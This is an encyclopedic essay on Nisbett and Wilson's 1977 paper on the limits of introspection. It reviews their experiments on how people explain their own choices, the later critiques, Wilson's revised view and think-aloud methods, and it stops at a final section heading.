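# Nisbett and Wilson's "Telling More Than We Can Know" and the reliability of self-report

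## The 1977 paper and its experiments

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is an article in *Psychological Review* by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, then both at the University of Michigan. It examines how people explain their own choices and feelings. When asked "Why did you take that job?" or "Why do you like him?", people usually answer without hesitation. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people mostly answer by judging what would be a plausible cause and naming it, not by looking inward and finding the cause, as most people would assume.

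In this debate, a *verbal report* is what a person says, when asked, about their own mental states or the causes of their behaviour. *Introspective access* is direct awareness of one's own mental states or processes, as opposed to inference about them. A report can be true without such access, just as someone can correctly guess why a neighbour sold a car without being directly aware of the neighbour's thoughts.

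Social scientists routinely asked people why they divorced, chose an occupation or preferred one detergent to another, and relied on their answers. But in the 1960s and 1970s, several cognitive psychologists denied that people have access to their higher mental processes. George Miller wrote in 1962 that "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking" appears in consciousness, and Ulric Neisser and George Mandler wrote much the same. Nisbett and Wilson sympathised, but they noticed that none of these writers had cited any data on judgement or choice. The evidence came from perception and memory, where people readily admit ignorance. People asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name will say that it just came to them, but people asked why they like a friend will give reasons. A sceptic has to explain where those reasons come from and why they are sometimes right.

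Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions. First, people often cannot report accurately how a stimulus affected a judgement or choice; sometimes they do not know that the stimulus was there, that their response changed, or that any inference took place. Second, when they explain themselves anyway, they may consult an *a priori causal theory*, a belief held independently of the case about what sort of thing causes what sort of response. Third, when the explanation is correct, it is because the theory happened to fit the case, not because the speaker observed the cause.

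The last claim, that even correct reports do not come from introspection, is the boldest. Wrong reports, however many, would show only that introspective access often fails, and the correct ones could still have come from introspection. Nisbett and Wilson therefore also compared people's reports with guesses by outsiders who knew only the situation, notably in an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows.

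Nisbett and Wilson distinguished the *content* of the mind (sensations, plans, the intermediate results of thinking) from the *processes* that produce it. They granted that a person knows more about their own mental content than any observer does, but argued that people may have no access at all to the processes. An acquaintance of theirs, after recalling his mother's maiden name, said he knew exactly how he had done it. He had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson considered this only an intermediate result, since it left open how the uncle's name had come to mind. The example illustrates the distinction well, but it also shows where the distinction becomes unclear. If every step a person can describe counts as an intermediate result, then no description could count as a report of process, and no evidence could count against the claim that people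 lack access to it.

The experiments mostly avoid this trouble because they concern which factors made a difference, and that can be measured. Wilson and Nisbett later described the design in *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior* (1978). The experimenters vary one component of a situation and compare people's responses to measure its real effect. Then they ask people what effect it had.

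### Older evidence: changed opinions and placebo pills

Nisbett and Wilson drew some of their evidence from published studies. In 1973 Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on a range of issues, including busing to integrate schools. A week or two later they put the students into small groups of people who agreed about busing, each with a planted student who argued persuasively for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came out against it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned them that the answers would be checked. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing from the start, and people who do not know that their opinion has changed cannot say what changed it.

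Other evidence came from unpublished interviews. In 1966 Nisbett and Stanley Schachter had given people a series of electric shocks of rising strength. Some of them first took a placebo pill, which the experimenters said would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Electric shocks cause these same symptoms, so Nisbett and Schachter expected people who took the pill to blame it for them and tolerate more shock. Those people took four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks.

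An experimenter then interviewed the twelve people in the pill group. When asked why they had taken more shock than average, a typical answer was that the person had built radios at thirteen or fourteen and had maybe got used to shocks. When asked whether they had thought about the pill, they typically said no, they had been too worried about the shock. Only three of the twelve reported having put their symptoms down to the pill. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, people typically found it interesting and thought that many others probably reasoned that way, but said that they themselves had not.

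Storms and Nisbett tried the same idea on insomniacs in 1970. Before going to bed, some took a pill they were told would arouse them, and others took a pill they were told would relax them. Both were placebos. Storms and Nisbett predicted, against common sense, that the arousal group would fall asleep sooner, because someone who lies awake with a racing heart and blames the pill has less reason to think they are upset. Someone who is still tense after a "relaxing" pill should conclude that they must be very upset, and so take longer to fall asleep. The arousal group reported falling asleep 28% faster than on earlier nights, and the relaxation group reported taking 42% longer. When asked why, they mentioned an exam that was now over, trouble with a roommate or girlfriend, or the time of the week. They insisted that they had forgotten about the pills after taking them.

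Other researchers could not reproduce the insomnia effect. Kellogg and Baron (1975), in *Attribution theory, insomnia, and the reverse placebo effect*, tested 42 insomniacs using what they considered a more accurate measure of sleep. The group treated like the original arousal group showed an ordinary placebo reaction, the opposite of the original finding. Bootzin, Herman and Nicassio (1976), in *The power of suggestion*, tested another 48 and also found that people responded in the direction the pill's description suggested. Nisbett and Wilson repeated the original percentages in 1977 and cited neither study.

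If the pills did not speed up anyone's sleep, then the people who said in the interviews that the pills had nothing to do with how quickly they fell asleep were right, and the finished exam may really have been the cause. Nisbett and Wilson answered a related doubt by arguing that even if the experimenters were wrong about the reasoning involved, something about the stimuli had made the difference, and people never mentioned it. That argument still works for the shock study, but it depends on there being a real difference to explain, so it does not work for the insomnia interviews.

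### New experiments on ordinary judgements

The older studies often depended on deceiving people, and deceived people may make mistakes they normally would not. Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran a series of small experiments on routine judgements, with little or no deception. Participants knew about the stimulus and their own response, and only had to say how the two were connected.

In one experiment, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. Some of the pairs were meant to influence their answers. For example, learning "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight such pairs made their target words more common, raising the average frequency from 10% to 20%. The experimenters immediately asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all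 of the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. This looks like partial insight. To check, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word:

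awareness ratio = (students who report an influence) ÷ (students whom the pair influenced)

Nobody can observe how many students a word pair influenced, so Nisbett and Wilson estimated it as the number who gave the target word after learning the pair minus the number who gave it without having learned the pair. As an invented example, suppose that 100 students learn the pair and 100 do not, and that 20 in the first group and 10 in the second say "Tide". About 10 of the 20 would have said it anyway, so the pair influenced about 10. If 5 students report an influence, the ratio is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. If 20 report one, the ratio is 200%, and about half of them must be mistaken.

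The actual ratios ran from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported being influenced by a cue that had worked, and for others, far more students reported an influence than the cue had probably affected. On this basis, Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even the students who said yes were aware of the cue's influence. Their inference is reasonable, but it rests on a rough measure. With 81 students and an average gain of ten percentage points, a typical ratio involves about eight influenced people at most, so two or three more or fewer would change it considerably. The ratio also compares only totals, so even at exactly 100%, the people who reported an influence may not be the ones the cue affected.

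The result Nisbett and Wilson found perhaps most remarkable concerned the halo effect, in which an overall impression of someone affects judgements of their particular traits. They reported it separately in *The Halo Effect* (1977). In the experiment, 118 undergraduates watched a videotaped interview with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, while the other half saw the same man being rigid and distrustful of his students. Most of those who saw the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as attractive, and a majority of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Yet the students strongly denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that these traits had made them like him less. They may have been partly right about his mannerisms,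 since he would have carried himself differently when acting cold, but this explanation is less plausible for his appearance and accent.

People also credited causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a selection from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the whole selection, while others read it without a graphic passage about the messiness of the baby's crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without both. Everyone then rated its emotional impact. Keeping or cutting a passage changed the average rating by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. But 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said that it had increased the impact, and two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said that it had had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson believed the students'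 reports of how moved they were, which concerned mental content, and disbelieved only their explanations of why, which concerned mental process.

In a similar study, 90 students watched a documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall and some with the projector out of focus. Neither distraction detectably affected their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one rating. Only 27% of those with the blurred picture said the same about the focus, the one case in which Nisbett and Wilson found reasonably good accuracy. An experimenter who apologises for a noise and then asks whether it mattered tends to encourage a yes. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that such hints could have contributed to the results of the Updike and film studies.

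### The stocking study

Nisbett and Wilson found the paper's most famous result by accident. They were trying to find out whether the smell of a garment affects what people think of it. That attempt failed, but they found that the garment's position affected people's opinions.

Under the guise of a consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passers-by to look at four pairs of nylon stockings, say which was the best quality, and explain the choice. The four pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, quote the shares for all four pairs, which Wilson and Nisbett published in 1978: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. These percentages fit counts of 6, 9, 16 and 21 people, a ratio of 3.5 to one between the right-most and left-most pairs. If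 position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in about one in seventy such studies.

Nobody mentioned the stockings' position spontaneously. When the interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or were "dealing with a madman". Nisbett and Wilson thought this was because a place on a table, unlike knit, sheerness or weave, doesn't sound like a reason for liking stockings.

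A separate study with 378 people found the same bias toward the right with four nightgowns, but these differed from one another. Retellings sometimes treat the two as one study. PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, for example, describes a single study with a survey "on nightgowns and nylon stockings". The difference matters because a shopper who praises one of four different nightgowns may be describing a real advantage, which is impossible with identical stockings.

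Later researchers found position effects in ordinary shopping too, though not always toward the right. In 1995 Christenfeld counted what shoppers had taken from supermarket shelves in southern California. Where a product stood in three identical rows, 52% of the items taken came from the middle row, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Nakajima and colleagues repeated the count in Japan and found a modest lean to the right. Where a product stood in four rows, shoppers took 616 items, 181 of them from the right-most row and 127 from the left-most. In a campus cafeteria, they estimated that customers took on average 129 pairs of chopsticks from the right-hand bin and 66 from the left. They suspect that this depends largely on which hand people use. In an earlier experiment in a mock shop, Nakajima and two other colleagues had put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm to influence which hand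 people used to pick items. Those who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the right-most row, and those who used the left took 63% from the left-most.

So position does affect choice, but the direction of the effect varies with the setting, and grabbing chopsticks is a different task from judging the quality of stockings. Kruglanski and colleagues ran a study closer to the original, using athletic socks, and found the preference for the right only when shoppers were under time pressure. The Japanese field counts also don't bear on self-report, because Nakajima and colleagues didn't ask customers to explain their choices.

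### What the authors conceded

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they chose the situations in large part because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. They added that most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to be inert had one, so their predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Still, because they chose the situations in the hope of finding errors, their results cannot show how often people are wrong in daily life.

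They also conceded that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. More seriously, they conceded that the stimuli may often have been necessary but not sufficient causes of the response. Suppose a student would have said "Tide" only if he had seen the ocean-moon pair and his mother used Tide. Then "My mother uses Tide" is a true answer, and perhaps it names the more important cause.

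Nisbett and Wilson did not claim to have shown that people could *never* report a process accurately. They wrote that testing this would require interrupting people in the middle of the process, telling them to attend to it and coaching them in introspection. In their own experiments, they asked their questions seconds or minutes after the response.

### Is position only a remote cause?

The best-known objection to the stocking study is that position is the wrong thing to ask about. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, credit the argument to Smith and Miller (1978). They distinguish the proximal cause of a decision, the information that triggers it at the moment of choice, from distal causes further back. Suppose a diner orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, and she believes this because her mother told her so when she was a child. She may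 have forgotten what her mother said, but it would be odd to say that her order had an unconscious cause, since she can state the belief she acted on.

People tend to look at a row of items one at a time, from left to right, and Newell and Shanks report that the 1978 paper confirmed this for the stocking shoppers. A shopper might prefer each pair to the last as long as it is no worse. Since no pair is worse than the one before it, each becomes her new favourite, and she chooses the rightmost pair after considering only quality. If so, "quality" is a correct report of what she weighed, and she is also right to deny that she was going by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday, whom nobody would describe as unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

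*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, similarly argues that sceptics mistake the target of introspection by testing whether people know the causes of a decision, when the proper target is the deciding itself. It also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with other things, such as reasoning about a decision or looking back on it.

How good is the objection? The rule is a conjecture, and in its strict form it predicts too much. Everyone who followed it faithfully would have chosen the fourth pair, and about 31 of the 52 did not. Perhaps people applied it loosely, or imagined differences between the pairs. The obvious thing to do would have been to ask the shoppers whether they had compared each pair with the one before, and, as Newell and Shanks point out, Nisbett and Wilson did not ask this. (They had come close to the same explanation themselves,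 though. They suggested that people brought along the habit of "shopping around" and held off on the garments that they saw early.)

The comparison with apartments is weaker than it looks, because apartments differ and the stockings were identical. The apartment she saw on Thursday may really be the best, and its merits would then explain her choice whichever day she saw it. But if the winning pair of stockings had been on the far left, then based on the shares, about 12% of shoppers would have chosen it instead of 40%. A shopper who says "I chose this pair because it is better" may be reporting her thought accurately and still be wrong about what caused her choice.

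"Why did you choose it?" can mean either what caused the choice or what the shoppers were thinking as they chose. The shoppers did not know the cause, and a market researcher who trusted their answers would have learned something false about stockings. But nobody checked what they were thinking, so the study gives no reason to believe that they got that wrong. The finding that people misjudge the effects of stimuli still holds despite the objection, but the further claim that people cannot observe how they decide needs a different kind of evidence.

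## Do people explain themselves better than observers do?

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their own choices no better than outsiders do, because they thought both explain a choice in the same way. If people could watch their own minds at work, their explanations should be better than an outsider's.

### Where explanations come from

According to Nisbett and Wilson, the a priori causal theories people use to answer a "why" question can have several sources. Some are explicit cultural rules, such as that drivers stop because the light changed. Others are implicit, such as that people are pleased when someone gives them flowers. People may also notice that two things go together, as when a golfer is always grouchy after failing to break 100. If none of this helps, they may pick a cause that seems similar in meaning to the effect.

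Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people learn much from noticing which things occur together. Loren and Jean Chapman had shown in the late 1960s that people can miss strong correlations when they have no theory that predicts them, and can see nonexistent correlations that their theories predict.

Suppose someone says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that such a person considers why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checks that their worst enemies were not there. An outsider could not make that check, but the person learns from it only who was at the party. They still have not observed the guests causing their enjoyment.

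If people explain themselves this way, they should be right when the real cause is on their mind, sounds plausible, and has few plausible rivals. Someone just punched by a stranger can say correctly why they dislike the stranger. People should do badly when the cause sounds too trivial, like the order in which they saw things, or is easy to overlook, like a friendly gesture that someone didn't make. They also tend to expect large effects to have large causes. The insomniacs Storms and Nisbett interviewed blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked overheated rooms and smoking before bed.

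A correct self-report does not prove introspection. In 1971 Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to each test score or financial indicator. In almost all the studies, the stated weights at least partly matched the weights implied by their judgements. But these professionals had learned in training what to look for, and could probably have stated the weights before seeing any cases. Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking a stockbroker which weights a neighbouring stockbroker uses. If those answers predict the first stockbroker's own judgements as well as the self-reports do, the self-reports are not evidence of introspection.

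### The observer comparison

In an *observer comparison*, researchers test whether people report the causes of their own responses more accurately than outsiders who have only a description of the situation.

Some early results suggested that people explain their own behavior no better than observers do. Latané and Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, but the people in their experiments denied that the others had affected them. People who only read about the experiments also said that the presence of others would make no difference. In the word-pair experiment, outsiders' guesses about which pairs would have an effect resembled the students' own reports, and neither matched the real effects.

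Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists had been too generous in treating any correct verbal report as a sign of awareness. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than those of observers given a general description of the stimulus and response.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed an experiment to produce both accurate and inaccurate reports. Women read a long application file for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Each of five facts about the applicant appeared in some files but not others: she was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would soon meet the reader.

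The readers then judged how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems, how intelligent she was and how flexible she would be. They also said how each fact had influenced each judgement. Observers never saw a file, but answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was quite physically attractive.

Each fact therefore had three numbers for each judgement: its real effect (the average rating with the fact minus the average without it), the average effect readers reported, and the average effect observers predicted. Nisbett and Bellows correlated these numbers across the five facts.

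| Judgement | Readers' reports with observers' predictions | Readers' reports with real effects | Observers' predictions with real effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 | similar to readers |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 | similar to readers |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 | .98 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 | similar to readers |

Nisbett and Wilson expected the exception for intelligence, because the culture specifies fairly clearly what should make someone seem intelligent. They chose the other combinations "with malice aforethought", knowing that several of the facts affect such judgements in ways that seem implausible. For example, people tend to rate someone more favourably if they expect to meet them.

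The .99 correlation between readers' reports and observers' predictions is the least informative of the four agreements. Because readers' reports correlate .94 with the real effects and observers' predictions correlate .98 with them, the two must correlate at least .85 with each other, however each group arrived at its answers. The groups' shared mistakes are better evidence of how they reached those answers. Readers and observers largely agreed about liking, sympathy and flexibility while both were wrong, and the natural explanation is that they relied on the same beliefs.

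Each correlation also rests on only five points. If we treat the five facts as a sample of all those the experimenters could have varied, the .14 for sympathy is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.85 to .91. Nisbett and Wilson called the readers' accuracy on the three judgements "literally nil", but five points are too few to establish that.

A tie also doesn't show that people lack introspective access. Someone looking out of the window and someone with a good weather forecast may be equally right about the rain, but the first person still sees it. A win for the readers wouldn't have settled the matter either, because Nisbett and Wilson allowed that private knowledge of mental content sometimes gives people an advantage. For example, someone may know that they loathe being slapped on the back by strangers, or that they weren't paying attention to the music. Nisbett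 and Wilson could have attributed the readers' advantage to such knowledge and still denied that people have access to their mental processes.

### The critics

Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, and had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also argued that Nisbett and Wilson defined causality in a way that made it impossible for their subjects to observe. In the experiment with the job applicant, for example, the effect of the spilled coffee is a difference between two groups of readers. Each reader belonged to only one group, so none of them could observe the effect.

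Smith and Miller also criticised the statistics, and comparing averages is a poor way to detect private knowledge. Suppose everyone overstates how much the coffee mattered, but the readers it influenced most also report the most influence. Each reader then knows something about herself that no observer could know. Averaging removes the differences between readers and leaves only the overstatement they share, so they look no better informed than the observers. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the data, they found what they considered clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. They recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have access, rather than whether they have it.

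Another critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argued that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest to people what the researcher expects. It also argued that using the similarity between subjects and observers as evidence confounds the test.

In 1980 Peter White published an article whose title described it as a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson. White's hypothesis was that people explain a response more accurately if they remember what went through their mind while producing it. If they were only applying general theories, such memories should not help. Sprangers, van den Brink and colleagues (1987), in *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson*, reanalysed White's data and found no evidence for the hypothesis. They also questioned his design and ran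 their own version with 51 undergraduates, which did not support the hypothesis either. White's result therefore no longer stood as a refutation, but the replication did little to confirm Nisbett and Wilson's claim, since an experiment with 51 people can easily miss a modest gain in accuracy.

By the time of White's next article, which directly followed theirs in the same journal issue, White no longer thought that such experiments could settle the question. In a passage that Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) quote in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, White wrote that the proposal had failed "largely because it is at present untestable". Nobody could establish how much introspective access contributes to a report, or had validly distinguished process from content. This left only the simpler hypothesis that knowing what happened in one's mind between stimulus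 and response does not make causal reports more accurate. Tests of that hypothesis had been inconclusive, and White expected further refinements to be "an empty methodological exercise".

White reviewed the debate again in 1988, and Johansson and colleagues say it had reached a standstill by then. They attribute this partly to the observer comparison, because so many things can influence what subjects and observers say. But White's verdict seems too pessimistic about the simpler hypothesis. Experiments can test whether people explain themselves better than observers do, even if a positive result would not show how they do it.

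### Moods

To find out whether someone understands the causes of their own responses, researchers need to measure those causes in that person. Wilson, Patricia Laser and Julie Stone did something like this in a 1982 study, which Wilson describes in *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002). College students recorded their mood every day for five weeks, along with things that might predict it, such as the weather, how they were getting on with friends and how long they had slept. The researchers calculated how strongly each of these correlated with each student's mood, then asked the students to estimate the correlations. A separate group, who knew nothing about the individual students, estimated the same correlations for a typical undergraduate at the university.

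The students were only moderately accurate, and the strangers did just as well. Both groups correctly thought that relationships affected mood. They also thought that sleep did, but the amount of sleep was unrelated to mood in almost all the students.

The strangers largely agreed with one another, presumably because they shared cultural theories, while the students agreed much less. Wilson infers that the students used private knowledge, and that it misled them about as often as it helped. If he is right, the two groups were equally accurate but reasoned differently, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had concluded from the job-applicant experiment that both groups reasoned in the same way.

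Wilson acknowledges that the mood measures may have been inadequate and that the researchers may not have asked about important predictors. The task also had little to do with introspection in the ordinary sense. Estimating how sleep and mood were related over five weeks requires memory and informal statistics. A person could be bad at both and still know why they were annoyed on a particular day.

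### Homes and films

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people about decisions they had just made. In each of three studies, they recruited 300 people to make 100 choices between two options. The options were imaginary rental homes in two studies and real films in the third. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants said how much each attribute had mattered to them.

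To check these answers, Morris and colleagues worked out from each person's choices which weights they had actually used. In the standard model of such decisions, the value of an option is a weighted sum:

value = (weight 1 × attribute 1) + (weight 2 × attribute 2) + … + (weight 9 × attribute 9)

A person who keeps choosing the larger home, whatever its kitchen is like, must be giving size a large weight. But many people do not weigh every attribute and add up the results. They may decide by a single attribute, treat all the attributes they care about as equally important, or note only which option is better on each one. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. The earlier researchers had therefore probably misjudged how much people knew about their choices.

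The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified, for every shortcut, whether they had used it, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues had also described the home task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation for the weights. Their average prediction was .44, and the highest was .80, which three of them gave. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average prediction of .32.

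Morris and colleagues then recruited observers and gave them a better chance than Nisbett and Bellows had given theirs. Each observer saw all the choices of one original participant and, unlike the participants, earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. Even so, the observers' average correlation for the weights was about .63 for homes and .32 for films, which was .17 and .25 lower than the participants'. The participants were also more likely to name the right method. Their advantage over the observers meets the stricter criterion for awareness that Nisbett and Wilson proposed in 1977.

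The task may have made accurate reports unusually easy, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. The table listed the possible causes by name, and all of them were plausible reasons for choosing a home or a film, so nobody had to discover that something as odd as position had influenced them. Participants were told from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report on it, and they had to wait seven seconds before each choice. Making 100 similar choices may also push people towards simple rules that are easy to describe. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without such people, the average correlations were still .75 and .82 for homes, and .52 for films, where fewer people had relied on one attribute.

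Farber (2026) found a much less favorable result in a student thesis on food choice. Only 12.9% of 471 participants gave the top rank to the factor that their choices implied was most important. With nine factors to choose from, random guessing would produce about 11%. But Farber inferred each person's priorities from only 27 choices, while Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed a large number of trials. Some of Farber's participants may therefore have known their priorities better than the estimates suggest.

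Participants' advantage over observers may come not from introspection but from theories about themselves that observers did not share, such as "I'm the kind of person who would hate a small home". Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films should have better theories about their own tastes, but they were no more accurate. Observers also did no better when they were demographically similar to the participant. Morris and colleagues accept that this evidence doesn't rule out the possibility, and suggest a further test: changing people's weights with subtle visual cues, whose effects would be hard to guess, and seeing whether people can report the change.

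Nisbett and Wilson could also have attributed the advantage to knowledge of content, since a participant who decided by size knows that they were looking at each home's size and meant to choose the larger one. But that reply depends entirely on the distinction between content and process, which Wilson had abandoned by 2002.

### What Wilson withdrew

In *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson agrees with critics that the distinction between mental content and mental process is "not very tenable". Suppose a song reminds Wilson of dropping a bag lunch out of a school window and nearly hitting a gym teacher. The teacher coached wrestling, which brings to mind Hulk Hogan and then Jesse Ventura, the wrestler who became governor of Minnesota. Each step could count as content, but the whole chain looks like a process, and Wilson can report it.

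Wilson replaces the distinction with one between the conscious self and the *adaptive unconscious*, the mental processes that guide perception, judgement and behaviour outside awareness. He thinks most of these processes are unconscious because the mind works more efficiently that way, whereas Freud thought that people repress painful thoughts. Wilson compares the adaptive unconscious to a collection of city-states rather than a single agent, because it has separate systems for tasks such as understanding language and recognising faces.

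Under the revised claim, people have no privileged access to the cause of a response when the adaptive unconscious produces it, and must infer the cause, as Nisbett and Wilson argued. They may then confabulate, or give a sincere but false account to fill a gap in what they know. People do have privileged access when the conscious self causes the response, and Wilson writes that the 1977 argument was wrong about such cases.

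Most responses may have a mixture of conscious and unconscious causes. Wilson imagines a customer who orders a chicken sandwich instead of her usual burger. She says that it tastes good and is a little healthier, which is exactly what she was thinking before she ordered. But perhaps she had passed a very overweight person earlier that day, which made her think about her own weight without realising why. She would then be right about what she was thinking but unaware of what prompted it. Wilson also takes seriously Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley's theory that an unconscious intention can produce both the thought and the action, so that the thought only seems to cause the action. If that happened here, even her thoughts about taste and health did not lead her to order the sandwich.

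Wilson later gave private knowledge a larger role than it had in 1977, when the party guest used it only to check for enemies. He lists it as one of four sources of explanations, alongside shared cultural theories, observations of which things occur together, and theories about oneself that others do not share. A stranger has only the cultural theories. But the extra information can also mislead people. In Wilson's example, a medical student who has just read about diabetes stands up quickly, feels dizzy and worries about her blood sugar. A stranger who didn't know about her studies would say, probably correctly, that she stood up too fast. Having this information may also explain why people trust their own accounts so much, since knowing a lot about a subject makes them confident whether or not it makes them accurate.

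Wilson kept the most surprising part of the original argument. Averaging over several studies, he found that people explained their own responses about as accurately as strangers did, though he admitted he found this hard to accept. He added that the research was limited and that strangers might do worse if psychologists studied a broader range of responses. For example, people clearly did better than paid observers when the responses were choices of homes and films.

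These results do not contradict the revised claim, because Wilson can say that the participants chose consciously. But the claim did not predict them either. People lack direct access to the adaptive unconscious by definition, so no experiment could disprove the claim that they cannot observe what it does. Experiments can still show how much of people's behavior it controls, a question Wilson calls "a very difficult one to answer".

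## Thinking aloud and explaining swapped choices

Nisbett and Wilson asked people for reasons after they had finished judging or choosing. A researcher can instead ask people to say whatever they are thinking while they work. The record is called a *think-aloud protocol*. Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended such records in *Verbal Reports as Data* and tried to work out which verbal reports researchers should trust. Without claiming that people have a special ability to observe their own minds, they treated what people say as behaviour that a theory of thinking has to explain, like reaction times or eye movements.

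### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon's model distinguishes short-term memory from long-term memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time, and people can report these directly. Long-term memory holds far more, but storing something new there takes about eight to ten seconds. Once people's attention moves on, they can report only what they stored in long-term memory and can retrieve.

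Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head attends to intermediate results, such as 315, and can report them. Someone adding 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7 and has no steps to report. Recognising a face also leaves only a result to report, as do skills that have become automatic with practice, which is why a novice can sometimes describe steps that an expert cannot. The model also fits the man who recalled his mother's maiden name by thinking of his uncle's, since he had attended to the uncle's name but not to how it came to mind.

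Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalization by what a person must do to turn a thought into speech. At Level 1, people say thoughts that are already in words, which should neither change nor slow their thinking. At Level 2, they first have to put an image or some other nonverbal thought into words, which takes time but should not change how they think. At Level 3, they may have to pick out thoughts of one kind, like drivers calling out every hazard they see, or produce information they would not normally attend to, such as the reasons for their actions. Inference enters at this level, and the extra work may change how they think.

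Several experiments supported these predictions. In 1973 Karpf had 40 people think aloud while solving problems about pairs of letters, and 20 others solve them silently. The two groups solved about the same number, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. In 1962 Gagné and Smith had people give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs. These people needed fewer moves than those who gave no reasons, and they later did better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey found in 1971 that giving the reasons silently also reduced the number of moves, so the benefit did not depend on speaking aloud. Having to find reasons had apparently made people plan more carefully, which is a problem for researchers who want to know how people solve puzzles when nobody asks for reasons.

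### What was wrong with the questions?

Ericsson and Simon attributed the errors that Nisbett and Wilson had collected to the way researchers had asked for the reports. Some questions made it easy for people to theorise. For example, an interviewer who tells someone that they took more shock than average, and then asks why they suppose they did, has given them enough information to answer without remembering anything.

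Other questions were about things that had never been in participants' memory. The readers of *Rabbit, Run* had to say how the story would have affected them without a passage they had read, so they had no such reaction to remember. Ericsson and Simon added, as Smith and Miller had, that people cannot remember a difference between their own group and another. They also believed that in most of the studies, the relevant thoughts had probably left short-term memory before anyone asked about them.

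Delay is the least convincing of these explanations. The students who named Tide explained their answers immediately, and still almost never mentioned the word pairs. Ericsson and Simon's model suggests a better explanation, that learning "ocean-moon" made "Tide" come to mind without any step that the students attended to. If so, Nisbett and Wilson were right that these students could not observe the cause and gave other reasons anyway. Ericsson and Simon acknowledged that they could only speculate about what people in these studies had attended to, because nobody had recorded it.

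They also pointed out that a correct answer is weaker evidence of memory when the question suggests it. If a researcher asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. If the person says without prompting that they were first trying to get X, it is harder to explain how they could have known this without remembering it. This is another reason to be cautious about the one-third of students who agreed, when asked directly, that the word pairs had probably influenced them.

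The two sides agreed about much of what people can report. Ericsson and Simon wrote that the feelings, plans and intermediate results that Nisbett and Wilson had counted as content are "exactly the kinds of information" that short-term memory holds. They saw a possible disagreement only about whether people are aware of ongoing mental processes. Their method does not depend on the answer, because people only have to report their thoughts and the researcher can infer the process. For example, a researcher who hears someone say "315" before reaching 765 can infer that they first multiplied 45 by 7.

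### Stated rules and sorted cards

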